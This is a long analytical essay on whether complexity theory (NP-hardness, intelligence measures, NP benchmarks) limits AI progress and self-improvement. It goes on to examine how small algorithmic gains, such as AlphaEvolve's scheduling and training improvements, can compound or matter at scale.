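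Some hardness theorems also predict failures that users can observe, without assuming anything about P and NP. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the system of reasoning behind modern SAT solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute a formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with at most one in each. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* confirms that such bounds apply to the solvers' running times. Solvers that can handle formulas with millions of variables from a chip can therefore fail on a few dozen pigeons. A thousand times as much computing power lets them handle only a few more pigeons, whereas a program that can count the pigeons and the holes can answer immediately for every n.

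## Measuring intelligence with problems of unlimited difficulty

Both claims depend on how one scores an agent. Unlimited room for improvement requires a scale with no maximum, and diminishing returns require a unit, because a gain is small only compared with another gain. Theorists have proposed several measures of intelligence, which differ on both points.

### One difference on four scales

Suppose two programs, A and B, plan delivery tours and have one day for each problem. A can find the shortest tour of 40 cities in a day, and each additional city doubles the time it needs. B works the same way but runs 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as fast, so it can handle ten more cities, or 50, in a day. With 1,000 cities, neither can find the shortest tour in time, so each produces a good one instead. Suppose A's tour is 1 per cent longer than the shortest and B's is 0.8 per cent longer.

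| Measure | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Largest instance solved in a day | 40 cities | 50 cities |
| Optimality gap for 1,000 cities | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Instances failed, one of each size up to 50 | 20% | 0% |
| Instances failed, one of each size from 41 to 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Instances failed, one of each size up to 1,000 | 96% | 95% |
| Time to solve 50 cities | 1,024 days | 1 day |

B looks slightly better in the first two rows and far better in the last. The first and last rows are equally correct. They describe the same fact, since the ten extra cities are the exponent in 2¹⁰.

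The share of instances failed is the least stable measure because it depends on the choice of test. For the same two programs, B's advantage ranges from one percentage point to a hundred.

B is clearly ahead in every row except perhaps the fifth, which most people would call a tie. Stretching or squeezing a scale never changes the order, but it can turn diminishing returns into steady or growing ones. So you can't tell whether returns diminish if you know only that B beats A.

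### A weighted sum with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the best-known formal measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent acts in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a right guess earns a dollar. Games, puzzles and exams all fit this pattern. The measure covers every environment that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent's universal intelligence is

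Υ = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit in that program halves the environment's weight.

The weights add up to at most 1, because no program in the programming language Legg and Hutter use is the beginning of a longer one. So no agent can score more than 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each one by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable, but programs can get arbitrarily close to its score. A program could do this with a large enough table of AIXI's first moves, because environments with long descriptions and rewards that come late add almost nothing to the score. There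 is no general method for working out the table, however. As agents' scores rise, the room left for improvement shrinks towards zero.

The measure also ignores computing time. It treats an agent as a rule for choosing the next action, however long the choice takes. If the task in an environment is to find shortest tours, a program that tries every tour earns the full reward, and so do A and B. NP-hard problems therefore leave no room for improvement under this measure.

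Telling A and B apart requires a deadline. Suppose an environment asks for the shortest tour of one city, then two, then three and so on, allows a day for each, and gives a reward of 2⁻ⁿ for n cities. The rewards add up to 1. A misses those from 41 cities onwards, which together are worth less than a trillionth. If the reward is 1/(n × (n + 1)) instead, the total is still 1, but A receives 0.976 and B receives 0.980. Legg and Hutter's sum includes environments with both kinds of reward, but in all of them the rewards must approach zero as the instances grow. The definition therefore builds in diminishing returns on an endless series of problems, so a low return on this scale is not evidence about the problems themselves.

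The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters every weight by at most a constant factor, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents, as *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges. Specialized agents score low in any reasonable language. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward, because that program can exploit regularities in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. A program that could only find shortest tours would score low for the same reason.

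### A hierarchy of opponents

Hibbard (2011), in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to easy environments than to difficult ones. This is only roughly true, because an environment can be simple to describe and still be hard, like Go on an n × n board, whose rules fit on a page. A very complicated environment is also easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

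Hibbard instead proposes a series of increasingly difficult sets of environments, in which an agent's score is the position of the most difficult set it can pass. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) defines this exactly for a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader both choose 0 or 1 and then see each other's choice. The predictor tries to match the evader, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor learns the evader if it matches every time from some round onwards.

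The running time of the evaders determines how difficult a set is. Hibbard took a standard list of the primitive recursive functions, which include n², 2ⁿ and a tower of n twos. Let fₘ(k) be the highest value that any of the first m functions on the list takes for inputs up to k. A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below fₘ.

For every m, some predictor scores at least m. It works like this:

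1. In round n, take the first n programs on a list of all programs as suspects.
2. Run each suspect on the game so far, with fₘ as the time limit, and drop those that would have made different choices from the evader.
3. Predict the next choice of the first suspect that is left.

Each wrong program on the list can cause at most one mistake, because the predictor then removes it. Only finitely many programs come before the evader's own, so the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

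Hibbard's original scale has no highest finite score, but it can't register improvements in a predictor whose score is already infinite. Ackermann's function is computable and outgrows every primitive recursive function, so a predictor that uses it as the time limit learns every evader at every level and gets an infinite score. An evader that runs this predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts still beats it in every round, as in Legg's theorem on prediction. Alexander and Hibbard point out that for any predictor, one can easily produce another that learns all the same evaders and at least one more, so predictive ability has no upper limit.

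Alexander and Hibbard therefore consider scales that use ordinals, which keep counting after all the whole numbers, beginning with ω. On one such scale, the level ω stands for a running time of n, ω² for n² and ω^ω for nⁿ. On another, level 1 stands for 2n, level 2 for n × 2ⁿ and level 3 for something like a tower of n twos. Suppose one predictor learns only the evaders that need fewer than n² steps, and a second learns those that need fewer than nⁿ. As with A and B, how far apart the two predictors are depends on the scale. The second predictor is infinitely many levels higher on the first scale (ω^ω instead of ω²), but only one level higher on the other (2 instead of 1).

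They also prove that a measure using ordinary real numbers cannot both have no upper limit and give every faster-growing function a higher number. If it could, there would be functions with scores above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on. There is always a function that outgrows all of these, and its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real number does. Squeezing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because the range could be stretched out again. But the proof covers all functions, including those that no program can compute. For a measure that only has to order the running times of actual programs, suitable real numbers exist, but the distances between them would be arbitrary.

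Hibbard's approach therefore supports the claim that room for improvement is unlimited, but it provides little evidence about whether returns diminish. It ranks intelligence with no upper limit but has no natural unit for the size of a gain. Legg and Hutter's measure has such a unit, but the trade-off is that it also has a maximum.

It is also doubtful how much of Hibbard's score reflects intelligence in the ordinary sense. Hibbard's earlier paper *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* calls the game a "computational resources arms race" and reports software experiments suggesting that this also holds for agents with modest resources. This is because the predictor, using the method above, can climb a level with just a longer time limit and without a new idea. Alexander and Hibbard see some role for knowledge, because an agent that tries one time limit after another has to know that each function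 it uses always gives a value. Proving this takes stronger axioms for functions that grow fast enough.

A predictor can also lose a trillion rounds and still count as having learned to predict the evader. Hibbard's version for finite machines corrects this by counting the time steps an agent needs to pass.

### Levels that depend on outside information

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that there is an infinite hierarchy of cognitive systems, meaning people, machines and combinations of the two, such as an astronomer with a space telescope. He modelled them as computers that receive advice, which is outside information that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. Advice need not be computable. For example, the advice for length n could be the n-bit program that runs longest before stopping. Like a busy beaver value, this would be enough to determine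 which n-bit programs ever stop.

With more advice, a system can solve strictly more problems, so the hierarchy has no top. Some of its levels correspond roughly to human intelligence, and infinitely many lie above them. But nobody knows how to obtain the advice, so Wiedermann expected future machines to solve only the kinds of problem that people can solve in principle, though much faster and more reliably.

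Much like the digits of Ω, his levels measure how much uncomputable information reaches a system from outside, so an agent can't reach a higher level by thinking harder. The argument also allows very large differences within a level. In principle, A can do everything B can, but B finishes in a day what would take A almost three years.

### A test that can always grow

Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's or Hibbard's scores in general, so practical tests of AI have to use a sample of problems. NP-complete problems are a natural choice because a program can generate instances of any size and check a proposed solution quickly. An early example is NPHardEval (2024), whose three NP-complete problems are knapsack, the travelling salesman and graph colouring. Its instances stay fixed between occasional updates.

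*Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces NPPC, a benchmark intended to be impossible for models to saturate. It covers 25 NP-complete problems, 12 of which form the core. A model has to give an actual solution, such as a tour below a certain length, because it could guess a yes-or-no answer. Every generated instance has a solution. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 each attempted 90 instances at every difficulty level of the core problems.

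Accuracy fell as instances got larger on all 12 problems, usually to around 10 per cent or less at the highest level. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, still solved over half of the largest instances of one problem, which asks for a short string containing many given strings. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did best, with an average score of 0.62 over all problems and levels. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.51, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.49 and the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, 0.14.

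The collapse at level 10 is partly by design. Yang and colleagues used the models' own results to help choose the sizes, so that models would solve over 90 per cent of instances at level 1 and under 10 per cent at level 10. The averages also depend on which levels are included. Adding ten more levels that no model could solve would lower DeepSeek-R1's average from 0.62 to 0.31.

The largest instances are also tiny compared with what solvers can handle. At level 10, the 3-SAT formulas have 80 variables and 80 conditions, or one condition per variable. Random formulas become hard at a ratio of about 4.27, so an ordinary SAT solver would solve these in a fraction of a second. The travelling salesman instances have 40 cities. The bandwidth problem is to number the points of a network so that connected points get nearby numbers. Its largest networks have eight points, so a program could try all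 40,320 numberings.

NP-hardness therefore can't explain why the models failed. They had to work without tools, and they couldn't carry out a long calculation in writing without losing track. DeepSeek-R1, for example, avoided checking the connections in one vertex cover instance because this would be "time-consuming", and elsewhere it copied patterns from the worked example or said it would guess. The stronger models wrote less on the hardest instances than on moderately difficult ones, which suggests that they were giving up.

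Yang and colleagues left models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 for a later update, so the published scores show how models performed as of early 2025. They argue that tools wouldn't make the benchmark useless, because no known tool solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time. That argument holds for the generator, which can always produce larger instances, but a model that could call standard solvers should have little trouble with most of the published levels.

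### Easy and hard twins

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that lets models write programs. It pairs 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives that have efficient algorithms. For example, colouring a network with three colours is NP-complete, while colouring it with two is easy. A language model repeatedly rewrote each problem as a practical story, without the textbook wording, until a panel of four other models failed or ten rounds had passed. Automatic checks were meant to ensure that the answer stayed the same. This produced 2,114 problem statements. Twelve models each wrote one Python program per statement, and each program had to pass every test.

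On average the models solved 63.8 per cent of the easy statements and 35.4 per cent of the NP-complete ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94.4 and 68.4 per cent. All twelve did worse on the NP-complete statements, but Sayeedi and colleagues give reasons not to read the difference as a measurement of computational hardness.

The wording of the problems affected accuracy at least as much as whether they were NP-complete. With the original wording, accuracy was 86.0 per cent on the easy problems and 61.4 per cent on the NP-complete ones, a difference of 24.6 points. Rewriting the easy problems lowered accuracy on them by 29.6 points. After the last round of rewriting, the difference between the two kinds had fallen to 14.5 points.

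When Sayeedi and colleagues raised the time limit for NP-complete problems from one second to ten, average accuracy rose only from 28.5 to 31.9 per cent. They conclude that most of the programs were wrong or didn't run, rather than correct but slow. The small increase alone doesn't prove this, because correct programs with exponential running times would also gain little from the extra time.

The kinds of failure are better evidence. Sayeedi and colleagues report how many individual test cases failed and why, from which one can work out the shares of all test cases:

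| Result | NP-complete problems | Easy twins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passed | 39.1% | 62.4% |
| Program crashed | 26.9% | 8.7% |
| Wrong answer | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Too slow | 13.8% | 11.4% |

Crashes account for about 18 points of the 23-point gap between the two columns, and slow programs for only two or three. The last row is not an exact comparison because the time limits differed; the easy twins always had two seconds. Nearly half of the crashes came from malformed or cut-off code, which has nothing to do with complexity classes. Perhaps the models wrote longer programs for the harder problems and hit their output limit.

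A model could in principle score 100 per cent on this benchmark. To grade the answers, Sayeedi and colleagues wrote a reference program for each problem and ran it on every test, so all the instances are small enough for known methods. GPT-5.6 Sol can improve by at most 31.6 points, and a model could gain those points by writing careful code, without any new algorithm.

### Contests with no full marks

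In some programming contests, nobody knows the best possible score. The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests on optimisation problems such as routing and scheduling, many of them NP-hard. Contestants have from a few hours to several days to write a program. The program then runs for a few seconds on each hidden instance and earns points for the quality of its solutions.

AI systems rose quickly in these contests during 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI turned 40 past problems into a benchmark called ALE-Bench, and in May its agent came 21st among about a thousand entrants in a live contest. In July an OpenAI model came second in AtCoder's ten-hour world final, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In December Sakana's agent won a four-hour contest against about 800 people, using about $1,300 of computing.

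These results are more informative about rank than about how much room for improvement remains. Dębiak's score in July was about 9.5 per cent higher than the OpenAI model's, but the organisers choose a new scoring formula for each contest, so percentages can't be compared between contests. There is also usually no equivalent of the lower bounds that Cook's team computes for tours, so a winning program could be very close to the optimum or far below it.

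### Reasoning, solver or computing time

Once a model can write and run programs, a high score on NP-hard problems can have several causes. The model may have interpreted the problem correctly and chosen a suitable standard solver, in which case the people who wrote the solver deserve much of the credit for the size of the problems it can handle. The model may instead have written a better solver, as the SATLUTION agents did, or run an ordinary method for longer.

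A ban on tools, as in NPPC, leaves reasoning as the main explanation for a high score, but it tests a model under conditions in which few people would use it. Even a person who understood a formula with 80 variables perfectly would probably use a computer to solve it. Contests fix the running time of the finished program, so more computing power can't help at that stage, but they don't fix the amount of computation used to find the program. A model can try thousands of versions in four hours, far more than a person can.

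A more informative test would use families of instances that grow in size and report the largest size an agent solves at each of several computing budgets. It would report the computation used to write the program separately and include a standard solver's results on the same budgets. A and B would produce two parallel lines, ten cities apart, each rising by one city whenever the budget doubled. Running A's program on more machines would only move an agent further along A's line, whereas finding an algorithm with a lower exponential base would give it a steeper line.

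## When small gains have large effects

Critics of the idea that AI could transform the world often argue from complexity theory that a more intelligent agent will be only slightly better at hard problems, and that being slightly better will make little difference. The second claim needs its own argument, because the value of a shorter route in the traveling salesman problem, for example, depends on who uses it and for what. Ramez Naam made such an argument in two blog posts in early 2014.

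### Naam's model

Naam assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose a whole team of researchers has intelligence 1, and designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. Naam considered an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it. That AI can do 2 units of work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. This is about 71 per cent of its own intelligence, so every AI would design a less intelligent one and progress would stop.

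This arithmetic conflicts with its own starting point. A team with a capacity of 1 could only have built a mind of level 1. If it built one of level 2, a capacity of 1 must be enough for 4 units of work. The AI can then do 8 units of work and reach √8, or 2.83, well above its own level.

A chart in Naam's second post, by a reader named Paul Baumbart, assumes that an intelligence of level 1 can build one of level 2. If the difficulty of building level N grows as N², the next levels are 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching a limit of 4. Naam concluded that a runaway is ruled out by almost any difficulty that grows faster than in proportion to intelligence.

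Gwern replies that an AI can copy itself, so it can produce another AI of its own level with almost no effort, which refutes the 71 per cent figure. Gwern also argues that growth doesn't have to be unlimited to matter. In Naam's model, an AI near the ceiling is almost four times as capable as the entire team that built the first one, and its owners can run as many copies as they have computers for.

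Gwern also objects that the model holds resources fixed. The ceiling of 4 exists only because every designer gets the same amount of time. If one period is the time the original team needed, the AI at level 2 does 8 units of work per period, so it can design a mind of level 4, which takes 16 units, in two periods. Going from 4 to 8 takes four periods, and from 8 to 16 takes eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but the doublings never stop. The table compares three assumptions about how much work it takes to design a mind of a given level, each with the team reaching level 2 in one period.

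| Work needed to design level N | Ceiling if each design gets one period | Periods needed to reach level 16 |
|---|---:|---:|
| proportional to N | none | 4 |
| proportional to N² | 4 | 15 |
| proportional to 2ᴺ | 4 | more than 1,000 |

Although the ceiling is the same in the last two rows, the AI keeps improving at a steady pace when the required computation is N² and almost stops improving when it is 2ᴺ.

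More hardware has the same effect as more time. If every designer has twice the computing power of the one before, and level N requires N² computation, designers reach levels 2, 4, 8 and 16 in one period each. Companies add hardware at such rates for a while. According to S&P Global (2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $44.9 billion of capital investments in one quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. But Alphabet can't keep doubling its investments for long. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that they came to $51.4 billion in the next quarter, or 121 per cent of the cash its business generated.

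The disagreement is over how fast the work needed for each improvement grows. Baumbart's chart defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, which makes this an empirical question about how much research it takes to double the speed of research. According to the blog post *Why AI may not foom*, the time between doublings stays constant if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and growth is slower than exponential if it takes more. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that those who expect AI to improve itself rapidly rely on implausible assumptions about growth.

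Naam thought it quite likely that the difficulty of designing a mind grows exponentially with its level, because the difficulty of finding the shortest tour or simulating a quantum system grows exponentially with size. But that growth applies to solving ever larger instances exactly, and nobody has shown that designing a mind of level N means solving an instance of size N. We therefore can't tell from complexity theory which row of the table is right.

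Gwern adds an analogy with brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and it is hard to argue that humans are 113 times as intelligent. The returns to each extra neuron presumably diminished, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade the planet. The analogy is limited, since elephants have three times as many neurons as people, and much of what people can do comes from language and inherited knowledge.

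### Hard problems inside self-improvement

People who discuss self-improving AI online have argued, more specifically, that an AI trying to build better chips and faster software would soon run into diminishing returns because both tasks involve NP-hard problems. Laying out a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, and deciding which values a program should keep in a processor's few fastest memory slots amounts to colouring a network.

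Engineers have always used heuristics for intractable problems, so progress doesn't depend on solving them optimally. Training a neural network is a clear example. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples. Developers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable weights by changing the weights step by step to reduce the errors. This method isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, but a network can be useful without them.

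For some of these subproblems, one can estimate how much a perfect solution would add. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made the operation 23 per cent faster and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent increase in speed cuts running time by about 19 per cent, so the operation must have accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the training time. Even if the operation took no time, training would be only about 5 per cent shorter.

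Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions and choose their memory slots, show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Why AI may not foom* cites an estimate that three decades of compiler research, up to 2001, made typical programs 3.3 to 8.1 times faster. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would have grown more than a million-fold in that time.

These figures weaken the argument that NP-hard subproblems will hold AI back. If the best known heuristic comes within a few per cent of the optimum, an AI loses only those few per cent by not finding the optimum. The figures also show that an AI can't speed itself up much by solving these subproblems better. It may gain more by finding good heuristics faster. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the system took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work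 that had previously taken people months.

### Gwern's eight steps

Gwern reconstructs the whole argument from complexity as eight steps, and considers it valid but unsound. The steps differ a good deal in how well they hold up:

1. *Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.* Many are in their general form, such as planning or playing Go on a board of any size. But the instances that come up are often much easier than the worst ones, and an agent can sometimes change the task.
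2. *Such tasks are solvable only for small instances.* This is true of exact answers to the hardest instances. It is false of the tour of 81,998 Korean bars and of chip formulas with millions of variables.
3. *The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.* This is true if the agents run the same exponential method on different machines, but a better algorithm can more than double the solvable size.
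4. *Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward.* Complexity theory contains no information about rewards, so this needs evidence from outside it.
5. *Slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences.* This fails if the rewards compound.
6. *So even an AI that is the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.* This follows from the first five steps and is no more certain than the weakest of them.
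7. *If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.* This doesn't follow, because a million small effects can add up to a large one.
8. *So AI as a whole will make little difference.* This rests on everything above it.

Gwern's attack on the third step relies partly on hardware and careful programming, which can make a method thousands of times faster. Gwern infers that the method can then solve instances several times as large. This is true if the method takes n³ steps, because a thousandfold speed-up multiplies the solvable size by ten. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps, the same speed-up only adds about ten to the solvable size, so Naam's side has the stronger argument here unless the algorithm changes too.

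The case against the first step is stronger. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers, so people who can work on them need never fear running out of work. But chess and Go, his examples of what AI can already do, are also intractable in their general forms. Programs became better than every human player without playing perfectly. To overtake people on a hard problem, a program only has to beat the methods that people use.

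Gwern writes that any one of the objections is enough to destroy the argument. This is logically correct, but the argument's conclusion could still be true, since AI could have small effects for reasons unrelated to complexity. Gwern concludes, more modestly, that anyone who wants to derive limits on AI from computing resources would have to trace how computing power affects performance on particular tasks, and how that performance affects economic or military outcomes.

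Yampolskiy reaches a similar view in his reply to Walsh. He accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but points out that an AI can count as superintelligent without solving them. He also notes that many solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty, and that the physical limits on computing may be too far away to have observable effects.

Yampolskiy is less convincing when he writes that other kinds of computer would avoid most of the limits that complexity theory describes. Quantum computers offer at most a square-root speed-up on searches without exploitable structure, and machines that could compute what no ordinary computer can are hypothetical. He thinks Walsh's strongest objection, which does not concern complexity, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it.

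### One improvement used many times

A small gain on an NP-hard problem can be worth a lot in Google's data centres. A program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processing power and memory, and a machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. Fitting the jobs onto as few machines as possible is a version of bin packing, which is NP-hard.

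AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that scores how well a job fits on each available machine. According to Google DeepMind, the formula had been in use for more than a year by May 2025 and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The May 2026 update doesn't revise that figure but reports other gains, such as a 20 per cent cut in the extra data that one of Google's databases writes to storage.

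In July 2026 Alphabet planned capital investments of $195–205 billion for the year, with about 60 per cent going to servers, according to S&P Global. The server share is around $120 billion, and 0.7 per cent of that is about $840 million. This is only a rough estimate of the formula's worth, because Google measured the 0.7 per cent on an older set of machines and may not use Borg in the same way on all the new ones.

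Google has since described a second improvement to Borg. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, explain that the scheduler has no advance information about how long each virtual machine (a customer's simulated computer) will run. About 88 per cent of them last less than an hour, but these use only 2 per cent of the resources, so it matters most where the scheduler places the few long-lived ones. The new method keeps revising its predictions of how long each one will run. If a virtual machine expected to last 0.2 days is still running after a day, the method may predict another four days. The scheduler groups virtual machines that will probably finish at about the same time, which leaves more physical machines empty and available for large jobs.

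This raised the share of empty machines by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points, and each point typically saves about 1 per cent of a cluster's capacity. In simulations, a more elaborate method adds only about 0.4 points. The returns fell steeply from one method to the next, as we would expect if the reply is right. Yet if a 0.4 per cent capacity saving applied to all of Alphabet's new servers, it would be worth nearly half a billion dollars.

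Small gains have large effects here because someone finds an improvement once and millions of machines then use it. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, makes the same point about whole AI systems. He agrees with Naam that an AI won't improve itself within days, but notes that anyone can copy the best chess program, so computers together play far more strong chess than the world's few thousand best players. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need about a hundred after ten years and one after twenty. Many copies of such an AI could therefore have enormous effects, even if it never became more intelligent.

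### Contests

A small advantage can also decide who wins, and in many contests the winner takes most of the reward whatever the margin. Gwern's example is a match between the chess program Komodo, with a rating of 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of winning a best-of-five match. (Since a draw counts as half a point, a score of 0.94 could also mean 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games, in which case Komodo would almost never lose a match.)

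But 94 per cent isn't a small advantage to begin with. A slight one needs many more games before it becomes decisive:

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that the games are independent and that the weaker player doesn't learn. A trading firm that makes thousands of similar bets a day corresponds to the last column, while a government that fights one war plays too few games to reach the second.

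Competition between firms can have a similar effect. Gwern mentions haulage companies, whose profits are only a few per cent of their revenue. Suppose a company spends $60 of every $100 of revenue on transport and keeps $3 as profit. Planning software that cuts transport costs by 2 per cent saves $1.20, which raises profit by 40 per cent. The company can use this money to lower its prices and take customers from its rivals, but the advantage lasts only until they have equally good software. *Why AI may not foom* cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that such insights usually leak between companies, through conferences and through staff who change jobs.

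### All or nothing

For some tasks, an almost correct answer is worth nothing. If a single bit of a decryption key is wrong, the message comes out as gibberish. A proof with a gap may help whoever tries next, but it doesn't establish the theorem. The value of BB(5), for example, remained unproven until the last machine was settled.

The effect of a small gain then depends on how close the agent already is to success. An attacker who can try 2⁶³ keys before a message loses its value has a 50 per cent chance of finding a 64-bit key. A computer twice as fast adds one bit to the length of key the attacker can search in full, which raises the chance to 100 per cent. Against a 128-bit key, the same gain raises the chance from one in 2⁶⁵ to one in 2⁶⁴, which is still practically zero.

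On all-or-nothing tasks, most small gains therefore make no difference, but a few turn failure into success. An agent far from the threshold for success is more likely to cross it with a better algorithm, such as the attack on HAWK, than with a faster computer.

### Compounding

Small gains can also compound over many steps. If a plan has 100 steps that all have to succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes the plan 37 per cent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it 90 per cent of the time. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Gwern suggests that human intelligence similarly makes little difference to any one decision, but that its effects add up over a lifetime.

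With compounding, an investment that earns 7 per cent a year grows 29-fold over 50 years, and one that earns 8 per cent grows 47-fold.

Compounding matters most for self-improvement. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, so it helps to produce its own successors. Seventy such improvements would double the speed of training. At one every three months, that would take over 17 years, which is slow compared with the recent growth in hardware spending. Small gains compound into a large one only if new gains of similar size keep coming. If each improvement were half as large as the last, as in Walsh's example, they would add up to only about 2 per cent.

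### When gains stay small

A small gain is likely to have only a small effect if nobody is competing for the same prize. Nagata set a record by shortening the World TSP tour by 44 metres, because the record goes to the shortest tour by any margin. Those 44 metres would make no practical difference to someone travelling the route.

The payoff may also have a limit. If a program wastes 3 per cent of a data centre's capacity, improving it can recover at most that 3 per cent. Once improvements have recovered most of it, greater intelligence can't raise the percentage much further, and a larger fleet only makes each remaining fraction of a per cent worth more.

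Other bottlenecks can also cancel out a large gain. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a programmer who spends 5 per cent of the working day looking through code. A tool that did this instantly would make the programmer only about 5 per cent faster. If an AI's thinking consists of many processes that each take a small share of the time, nearly all of them have to improve before the whole becomes much faster.

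Hertling applies this to testing. Suppose an AI has 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each needs ten hours of training and two hours of tests. Trying them one after another takes 1.4 years, no matter how quickly the AI came up with them. Hertling assumes that the AI already uses all the computers available to it, so it can't run the tests in parallel. With ten times as many computers, the same work would take about seven weeks. A more intelligent AI might also need fewer tests, if it could tell in advance which ideas were worth trying.

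Finally, the cost of a gain may rise faster than its benefit. FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent, which saves over 15,000 kilometres a year according to Google DeepMind. If the percentage refers to distance, the vehicles on these routes now cover about 129,000 kilometres a year. Shortening the routes by a further 0.01 per cent would save about 13 kilometres a year, or about $20 at an assumed $1.50 per kilometre.

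Suppose the deliveries change every working day, so the routes have to be planned again, and finding this last 0.01 per cent takes 100 processor cores an extra hour each time. At five cents per core-hour, the computing costs $1,250 over a year of 250 working days, more than 60 times what it saves.

A larger company could also lose money on the extra searching. If its vehicles drove a billion kilometres a year, shortening its routes by 0.01 per cent would save $150,000, but it would have thousands of times as many routes to plan, and the extra searching would cost nearly $10 million. The larger company would, however, profit from a better algorithm. If it spent $100,000 on finding one that shortened every route by 0.01 per cent in the same computing time, it would get its money back within a year, while the smaller company would need 5,000 years.
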